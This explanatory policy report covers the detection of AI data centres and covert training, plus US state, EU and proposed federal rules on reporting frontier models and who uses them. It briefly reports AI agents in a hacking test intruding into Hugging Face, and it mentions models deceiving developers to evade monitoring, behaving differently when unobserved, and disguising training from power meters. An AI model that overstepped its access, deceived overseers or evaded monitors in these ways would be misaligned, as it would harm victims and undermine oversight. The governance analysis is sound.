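Satellite images show where a building is, when construction started and what cooling equipment it has. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) doubt that an analyst could use these images to tell an AI data centre from another kind, and think even some industrial buildings could be mistaken for data centres. Infrared images may help show whether a data centre is in use, because its temperature may vary little over the day while the chips run constantly.

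Permits and company documents add some details. Epoch finds candidate sites in public sources, then checks permits, documents and images against each other. Companies often announce their largest sites themselves. Meta's chief executive announced plans for a huge data centre, Hyperion, in July 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

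Sales records cover many more chips, but they may lead only to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report Epoch's figures for 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide:

- Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them.
- It attributed another 1.12 million to China.
- The other 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch had located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. TechSpot instead describes the 15% as the share in obscure sites that Epoch could not find. Koopmanschap and Barten's reading is more plausible, because Epoch surveyed only large and visible facilities. If the owners of all the located chips are known, Epoch could name the owner but not the building for more than 12 million chips.

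### Why capacity does not identify the model or its user

The same chips can run a public model in the morning and an unreleased one in the afternoon, because the developer only has to load different weights. Someone looking at the building could not tell which model was running, or whether the requests came from customers, a government agency or the developer's own staff.

The owner of a data centre may rent it out, and one site may serve several customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, use computers that belong to large cloud companies. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

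Most users of a restricted model don't need their own data centre. BT and the other Glasswing partners could send requests to Claude Mythos Preview over the internet, so a satellite image of their offices would not have shown that they were using it. Data centres are better evidence of who could train or run a frontier model on a large scale. Few companies and governments could do this, and most of them are already well known.

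### Finding a data centre that someone has hidden

Much of the research on detecting secret AI projects assumes an international agreement that limits AI development. Inspectors would then want to know whether a country was training a model at an undeclared site.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, examined how the chance of finding a data centre depends on its size. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one H100 chip. Their data centre counts come from a 2023 estimate that probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites.

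| Computing power | Electricity | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Units like ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

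The 10 MW facility is conspicuous because it would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The smallest facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

An image classifier by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed every one below. The sample was small, with only four sites in the smaller group. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

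These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They estimate that around a million chips, about 5% of the total, are unaccounted for, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The real limit is probably much lower, since those chips are unlikely to have one owner or be in one place.

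AI Futures is more optimistic about finding chips. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips if they agreed to control them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most are in enormous data centres, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of a million comes from public information, so access to those records may explain much of the difference.

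The missing 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, more than half the number that might fit in Colossus 2. Even a high detection rate could therefore leave enough chips for a serious secret project. The group's follow-up, *Additional research for Plan A*, describes its modelling of covert projects as substantially uncertain and says team members had different intuitions about it.

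A country could also train a model across many small sites instead of one large one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that financial and purchasing records are a good way to detect such training, because the total cost stays large. It estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million under one proposed agreement. But it concludes that no single method would defeat a determined government.

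Other proposals combine several sources. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest asking data centre suppliers for their records, inspecting suspicious sites and checking building designs for hidden rooms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods, some aimed at covert projects, but its ranking is an informal judgement of costs and benefits and does not give the odds of detection. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers sites on the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

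### Detecting training with a power meter

Inspectors who know where a data centre is may still want to know whether it is training a model or only running one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose putting a meter on the site's electricity supply. The operator could not tamper with the meter, and it would not need access to the chips.

During training, thousands of chips work through a batch of data together and then exchange results. They use a lot of power while calculating and less while communicating, and the cycle repeats about once a second. When a model answers users' requests, the work arrives irregularly, so power use has no steady rhythm.

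The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency can miss it. The researchers used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate, as long as the meter took at least two readings a second.

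The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the tracker. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but inspectors who watched for a whole day would still catch at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

A day has 288 five-minute periods. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a site with no hidden training would set off about three alarms a day, so inspectors could not treat one alarm as proof. Training that was visible in 27% of periods would set off about 78. If every hidden run were that visible, inspectors would catch almost all of them within a day, so the 13% that may escape probably stay unusually well hidden all day.

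Disguising a training run also takes more computing. In small experiments, disguised runs needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. On the same hardware, a project that would otherwise take 100 days would take 193 to 367. The increase could be different for a frontier model.

All the power data came from a simulation, and the researchers had to invent much of the pattern for ordinary use. The meter detects a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle could set off a false alarm. Measurements closer to the chips give the basic idea some support. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables identified training with 97% accuracy. Another study reached 98.2% using the chips' own sensors, but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them.

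A meter of this kind might have shown that someone was training a large model at a particular site in late August, when OpenAI started training its Navier–Stokes model. It could not have identified the model or the company renting the computers. Once training ended, the meter would have been even less useful, because 10,000 of OpenAI's own agents working on a mathematics problem might use electricity much as a busy public chatbot does.

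## What developers must report under California, New York and European law

A legislature can require a company to report what models it has, instead of relying on slower methods such as satellite images and power meters. The European Union has had such rules since August 2025 and California since January 2026, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these rules requires a developer to name the organisations that hold a restricted model.

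### Which companies and models the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had revenue over $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all qualify. A company that used its models only internally and sold nothing might not qualify, and it would then have no duty to report on internal use, however capable its models were.

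New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) now has nearly the same definitions as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but complained that it was not specific enough. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

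The EU's AI Act has extra rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

| Question | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any duties begin before public release? | Yes: 22757.12(a), (d) | Yes: § 1421(1), § 1422(2) | Yes, if the Act covers the model: Article 52, Code Measure 1.2 |
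| Do they cover internal use? | Yes: 22757.12(a)(10), (d) | Yes: § 1421(1)(j), § 1422(2) | Probably: Article 3(11), Recital 97, Code glossary |
| Must the developer say who has access? | No | No | No |
| Who receives the confidential reports? | Office of Emergency Services: 22757.12(d) | An office in the Department of Financial Services: § 1422(2) | The Commission's AI Office: Code Commitment 7 |
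| What is public? | Safety framework, transparency reports: 22757.12(a), (c) | The same, and a list of registered developers: § 1421(1), (3), § 1428(6) | Summaries, where the risks call for them: Code Measure 10.2 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days: 22757.13(c) | 72 hours: § 1422(3) | 2 to 15 days: Code Measure 9.3 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation: 22757.15 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation: § 1427 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher: Article 101 |

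### A restricted release requires a public report

Under California and New York law, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. The developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys the model. Giving the model to one outside company counts, so a developer can't legally give a frontier model to 50 partners and keep the model's existence secret.

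The report must include the model's release date, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a largely unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control.

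A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains all the required information. Anthropic published a system card when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was almost certainly above the computing threshold, so Anthropic could not legally have supplied it to partners without disclosing anything publicly.

The laws make an exception for third parties that get a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Tests by UK AISI therefore don't count as deployment. A security company that tries out a model by using it to search the company's own code for flaws is harder to classify. A developer that wanted to delay its report could call its first partners evaluators, and a regulator could only disprove that by finding out what the partners were doing with the model.

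Developers can also redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Even an unredacted report may not contain much, because the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, as an analysis by the California State Assembly noted. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

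### What the states learn about internal use

A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but internal deployment does not trigger a public report. The summary is due every three months by default. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the state has to agree to it.

Neither law requires a list of internal models or the dates when staff began using them. A developer could presumably summarise the risks of its internal models as a group. It can't skip the assessments, because it has to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses internal risks, though it writes that framework itself.

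California's developers file their summaries through a portal linked from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Only officials who need the information may read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer has filed one.

New York's summaries are confidential too, although the clause that exempts them from records requests appears to cite the wrong section of the act. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. SB 53 expressly allows California to pass on incident reports and reports from employees, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries.

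Some models stay in-house for less than three months. Suppose a developer reports every 13 weeks and staff start using a new model at a random point in that cycle. The chance that a summary falls due within the first *w* weeks is *w*/13, for *w* up to 13. Mythos Preview spent six weeks inside Anthropic before its announcement, which gives a 46% chance. More often than not, a state regulator would hear of such a model no earlier than the public. The summaries are more useful when internal use lasts longer. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. About two summaries would have fallen due in that time.

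OpenAI published the proofs its Navier–Stokes model wrote, but publishing a model's output does not make the model itself available. As long as only OpenAI's staff used the model, neither California's nor New York's law would have required a public transparency report.

### What the EU learns, and when

Most of the EU's detailed reporting begins when a developer puts a model on the European market. Before then, a developer that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on the model's systemic risks and how the developer has reduced them, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the report must also describe how the model "has been used", including in the development, oversight or testing of other models. The AI Office could therefore learn about months of internal use, but only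 shortly before release.

Some duties start earlier. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will. The Code also requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life. It is less certain whether these rules apply to a model that a company never plans to sell.

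Kwon and Casper argue that the EU AI Act may cover models that developers use only internally. Under the Act, putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for one's "own use". Recital 97, an explanatory passage, adds that if a developer builds its model into a system that it puts into service, the model should count as being on the market. Companies usually connect internal models to tools and private code, which makes the models part of a system. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that this covers AI that speeds up commercial development. Their reading is plausible but untested, and a recital only helps to interpret the Act.

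If they are right, a company still has little to report about a model it keeps in-house. Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly the developer's general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents. The detailed Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers are stronger than those California or New York has under its law. For models already on the market when the rules took effect, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Commission could use its powers to ask a developer which organisations have a restricted model, if the Act covered the model and the question served to check compliance.

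In September nobody outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic could argue that it was not on the European market. If that argument held, the Commission might have had no more right to test the model than UK AISI did.

### Why the users can stay unnamed

Neither California nor New York requires developers to disclose in their transparency reports who has the model. The closest requirement is to state the model's intended uses, and a developer could probably satisfy it with "finding flaws in critical software," without naming any users. The EU's documentation rules also reveal little about who uses a model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires developers to give information about a model to companies that build on it, and to the AI Office on request. A company that receives this documentation doesn't learn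 who the developer's other customers are.

New York will know more about a developer's owners than about its users. A large developer must register with the state every two years, and a privately held one must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The state will publish the names of registered developers. Section 1429 also lets New York's office consider further reporting or publication requirements, so the office might be able to require access lists without a new law. But the examples in that section concern incidents and safety frameworks, so a developer could object that an access list goes beyond what the section allows.

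Government users have additional protection. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the NSA's contract required Anthropic to keep something secret that SB 53 would otherwise make public, the contract would prevail. The New York act has no such clause. Both laws exclude the federal government's lawful activities from their definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer would not have to assess the risks of the NSA's lawful hacking.

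SB 53's whistleblower rules would give little protection to an employee who leaked an access list to a newspaper. The rules cover staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, and only when those staff report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law, and keeping an access list secret is not a violation. Kwon and Casper note that the RAISE Act has no equivalent protections.

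### Incidents that the laws may not reach

Developers also do not always have to report unauthorised use. California and New York treat unauthorised access to a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview is not known to have obtained the weights or hurt anyone, so Anthropic probably did not have to report the group's access.

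The intrusion into Hugging Face is harder to classify. It caused no known deaths or injuries, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. But a critical safety incident can also involve a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such behaviour doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to produce it. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and lawyers could disagree about whether that exception applies.

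If it was a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI could have discovered it as early as 20 July, which would have made the deadline 4 August. New York's RAISE Act would have allowed only 72 hours if it had been in force. Neither law requires a developer to tell the victim, unless informing an authority about an imminent danger also informs the victim.

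The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in this respect. According to BCLP, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Theft of a model's weights could therefore be reportable in Europe even if nobody was hurt.

### Three gaps in the treatment of internal models

Kwon and Casper examined these laws and a proposed federal one in January 2026, and found three gaps in how they treat internal deployment.

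California and New York both require a developer's framework to cover the review of safeguards before staff use a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. A developer could give a model to hundreds of researchers and argue that they were still testing it.

Another gap is that internal models can change faster than the reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company may have treated each change as too small to report. The next quarterly summary would describe a system that is still changing. The EU's rule fits this problem better because it links new assessments to material changes in a model,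 but the developer still judges which changes are material.

Regulators know less than the developers and can't easily check what they are told. The states receive summaries without the underlying test data. New York's registration rule identifies the developers but not their internal models. In contrast, the US government stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies submit their trial plans to regulators before the trials begin.

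Kwon and Casper acknowledge that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. They think confidential reporting to expert officials could protect those secrets while giving regulators the test data, as it does in banking and other industries.

They also suggest applying the rules to models that do certain kinds of work, such as work that the company relies on or that involves access to sensitive systems. This would target the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company's description of the work. Another option is to apply the rules once a company uses more than a set amount of computing to run an internal model. Regulators could check this more easily, but the rules might then cover a harmless model that runs constantly and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

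The Commission's new powers let it demand more than a summary, which narrows the last gap. But it cannot ask about an internal model until it learns that the model exists.

### A proposed standard for internal-use reports

Because the laws leave so much for developers to decide, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed one reporting standard for all three. It goes beyond the legal minimum and covers both unreleased models and public models that staff can use with more access or fewer safeguards.

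A developer would decide whether to report by answering three questions:

1. Does the internal system pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released? It may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have training that makes hidden misbehaviour harder to rule out.
2. Has the previous argument for the system's safety stopped being valid, wholly or partly? If so, or if no such argument exists yet, the developer sends a new report within 14 days.
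3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer sends one even if no single change was large.

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, so under the 14-day rule a report would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. The quarterly report covers a system that changes a little every day, which is Kwon and Casper's example.

Each report would consider whether a model could cause serious harm by itself, and whether an employee could do so by misusing or stealing it. For both risks, the developer would look at means, motive and opportunity. A model's means include its hacking ability and its skill at hiding its reasoning. The developer can look for evidence of motive by giving the model a chance to misbehave when no one seems to be watching. The model's opportunities depend on its permissions and how closely the developer monitors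 it.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of means to weaken as models improve. They think motive will matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because a model can behave well during tests and not otherwise, so they want evidence on all three.

The standard also calls for measures of how much AI research the models do. A developer might report how much it spends on running models for research compared with how much it spends on researchers' salaries, or the share of its real programming tasks that a model can complete. Governments could use these figures as early warning of faster progress, even without knowing the name of the model responsible.

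Developers would have to include the strongest arguments against their conclusions and explain any evidence they left out. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether a developer had a good reason for omitting a test or had simply not done it.

The closest thing to an access list is a confidential annex on employees. It would include the number of people with each level of access, so a regulator might learn that 40 members of staff could use a version without safeguards. The annex is confidential because details of the company's defences would help a dishonest employee. It does not cover partner organisations, and the report as a whole can focus on the riskiest internal model, so even with an excellent report, a regulator might not know how many other models the company had or which outsiders used them.

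### One model, from internal use to public sale

Suppose a developer in California and New York is large enough for both states' laws to apply and has signed the EU's Code. Its new model exceeds all the computing thresholds. Its staff begin using the model on 1 February 2027. On 15 March, the developer gives it to 50 organisations for their own work, three of them in the EU. On 14 June, the developer puts it on general sale with extra safeguards. It sends both states an internal-use summary at the end of each quarter.

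| Date | California and New York | European Union | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February: staff start using the model | No notice due that day; the developer must follow its own framework | Notice that the model reached the threshold, if not already given; no Model Report yet | Nothing |
| 15 March: 50 organisations get it | Transparency report published by the time access begins | Model Report to the AI Office before the three EU organisations get access | The model exists, its intended uses and a summary of its risks; no users' names |
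| 31 March: end of the quarter | First internal-use summary that might cover the model | No new report because of this date | Nothing |
| 14 June: general sale | New transparency report if the model is substantially modified | Updated Model Report if the risks have changed materially | Anyone can try the model; still no names |

For the first 42 days of staff use, only the Commission has been notified of the model. The states receive their summaries 58 days after staff started using it and 16 days after the public could read about it on the developer's website. Under the proposed 14-day rule, the states would have heard about it by 15 February.

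The developer may never publish a second transparency report, because the extra safeguards might leave the weights unchanged, as with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The developer also sets out in its own framework what counts as a substantial modification.

Small changes to the case would delay disclosure. If all 50 organisations were American, the AI Office might not get a Model Report until the developer was ready to sell the model in Europe. If the 50 were evaluators, California and New York would not require a transparency report until 14 June, 133 days after internal use began.

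These laws do not automatically give a regulator the names of the 50 organisations at any stage. US officials might have the names through the federal government's arrangements for trusted partners, but those arrangements are voluntary.

### Enforcement and the threat of federal override

Employees can sue over violations of SB 53's whistleblower rules, but only California's Attorney General can sue for the fines. Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 suggests that his office is willing to sue a large developer. But a $1 million fine is small for such a company, less than a sixth of what the computing for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have cost at Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.

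From January 2027 California must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, and New York must do so from 2028. California's report will contain only anonymised totals, and neither state's report has to cover the internal-use summaries.

By the same January deadline, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. In *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department invites the public to comment on the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets a definition. This could matter for a developer with little revenue and a powerful internal model.

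The federal government could weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress could override one. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

California and New York can also accept reports under an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reports. New York would still require copies, but California would not. Because this substitution applies only to incidents, developers would still have to publish transparency reports and send summaries about internal use, unless federal law overrode the states more broadly.

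## Proposals for disclosing who has access

No law in force requires developers to name the outside organisations that use a restricted model, and most proposals for more openness would not either. These proposals focus on what models can do and how safely companies run them. They include research papers, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026), and a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House.

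| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | Who would learn it | Names outside users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use | How a company uses its own models | The public in summary; regulators and evaluators in detail | No |
| Tiered access | Who used a frontier model | The operator, under a regulator's rules | In its records only |
| Independent audits | Whether a company's safety claims hold | The public in redacted form; the board and some regulators in full | Not required |
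| Evaluators inside companies | The evaluators' findings | The public, minus confidential passages | Not promised |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk assessments, audits and incidents | The Commerce Department; the public in part | No |
| White House accord | Mostly unsettled | An external auditor and a board committee | No sign of it |

### What companies could report about internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for developers to answer about the models they use in-house. The questions cover models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems, even if those models are also sold to the public.

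| Category | Sample questions | Risks of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far is the model ahead of public ones in areas such as hacking? How does it score on tests of AI research? | Competitors learn about a new training run or the company's strategy, and may speed up their own work. Regular testing is a burden. |
| Usage | Which tasks does it do? Does it work unsupervised for minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Competitors copy the company's methods. The public or regulators object to how little people supervise the model. |
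| Safety mitigations | What monitors the model? Has the company tested whether the model can fool the monitors? | Attackers, or a misbehaving model, learn how to evade the safeguards. Weak results embarrass the company. |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? How does it respond to worrying behaviour? | Companies avoid looking for problems they would have to publish. Competitors point to each other's weaknesses to excuse their own. |

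Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or outside evaluators in confidence. They want a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days.

The question "Who has access?" covers employees but not partner organisations. A company would give the approximate number and seniority of the employees with access and say whether some have more access than others. Charnock and colleagues do not include this question among the four they would have companies answer first, which concern monitoring, safeguards, human review, and how internal models differ from public ones.

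One proposal gives lower priority to asking how many internal deployments a company has and how long each has been running. That makes sense if the aim is to judge safety, because a model's tasks and permissions matter more than how long it has been in use. But outsiders need a start date to estimate how far ahead of the public a company's staff are.

Readers could not easily check such a report. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a false statement stays on the record, but this seems optimistic when nobody outside the company can discover that the statement is false. Outside checks are possible, though. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's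 most capable internal models.

### Tiered access and traceable users

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would sort AI systems into three tiers and attach conditions of access to each:

- **AI for Learning** covers deliberately limited systems for education. Anyone could use them anonymously.
- **AI for Exploration** covers more capable systems for research and business. Users of the stronger ones might have to register and prove their identity.
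- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations would get them, and the operator would record who they were and what they did.

A system's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record, and the strictest of the four results would apply. A product sold for schools would therefore move to a stricter tier if it could act for long periods with authority over other systems. Toh and Jain want an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, to define the tiers, because nobody checks developers that sort their own models.

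In the top tier, every use would be "traceable to an accountable party". If each person had a separate login, records of use could have helped investigators trace the Discord group's use of Claude Mythos Preview to the contractor who apparently helped the group. But the accountable party is not always the user, as in the cases of the stolen API keys and relay accounts. Toh and Jain acknowledge that tiers would not eliminate misuse and do not propose publishing the records.

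The plan would also seriously disadvantage ordinary users. Fable 5 was near the frontier and sold to the public, so a strict reading of the plan would have limited it to vetted organisations. People who favour faster public release would see that as a setback.

### How much an auditor can see

An auditor checks a company's claims against evidence that the public cannot see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" based on how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses one system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information and examines the whole company, including its internal deployments. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers move to this level soon. At the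 fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, with little background information. At the middle level, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal calculations. At the highest, the evaluator can inspect all of them and retrain the model. The time allowed for testing also matters. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With deeper access, an evaluator could misuse a model that lacks safeguards or carry one company's secrets to another. Temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms would reduce these risks.

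More access helps with some audit tasks more than others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulates three kinds of audit. When the auditor was measuring bias between two groups, asking more questions and using more computing power helped more than seeing inside the model. Seeing inside the model was decisive when a dishonest developer passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. These two simulations used small models built for the experiment, so the results could differ for a frontier model.

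To find out who is using a restricted model, an auditor would need contracts and account records, but might not need to query the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and interview staff. An auditor with that access could check a list of who can use the model, but only if the terms of the audit covered it.

The terms for outside investigators can be narrow. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

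### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company and can see much more than an ordinary tester. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar pledge days later, agreeing that they should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the talks, who said the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

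The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Such a ban could make comparisons across companies, like METR's, harder.

Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said it let evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, it could veto the programme's first public findings. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. Readers would then at least know that something important was missing.

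Customer names are the sort of information a company might redact. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An evaluator who found an undisclosed intelligence agency on an access list might therefore be unable to publish that finding.

The companies also choose their evaluators. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organisations argued in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September that audits must be mandatory and independent, because voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow (ARI, 2026).

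### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. In early September the bill was still before two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill uses the same computing threshold as California's law but adds a test based on spending. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A "very large" one has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The lower revenue test would cover some companies that mainly use their models internally, but not one that sells almost nothing.

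The bill's main reporting duties resemble New York's, with the Commerce Department in place of the state: public reports on new models, confidential summaries about internal use, and a published list of large developers. Its reporting, registration and verification rules do not require developers to list their users.

An exception for "confidential deployment" could make some restricted releases more secret than they are now. A developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons can postpone the public report until it supplies the model to someone without those obligations. It only has to send the report to the Commerce Department by the time confidential access begins.

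Under this bill alone, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview, bound every partner to confidentiality for security reasons, and told the Commerce Department about the model while telling the public nothing. California's law requires a public report in that situation, though a developer can redact it. But according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers and is aimed at laws such as California's and New York's. In a sponsor's statement, the Office of Rep. Obernolte presents "a single, clear national standard" as an advantage. The ARI letter urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

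The bill is stronger on audits. Every very large developer would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation and give it unredacted records. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The report would have to describe any material limits on what the verifier could see.

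The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days. If a federal or participating state official thought the redactions went too far, a senior Commerce Department official would review them within another 30 days. This would give evaluators and companies an official to settle the kind of dispute that Reuters described. But the public could not obtain the full reports through a records request.

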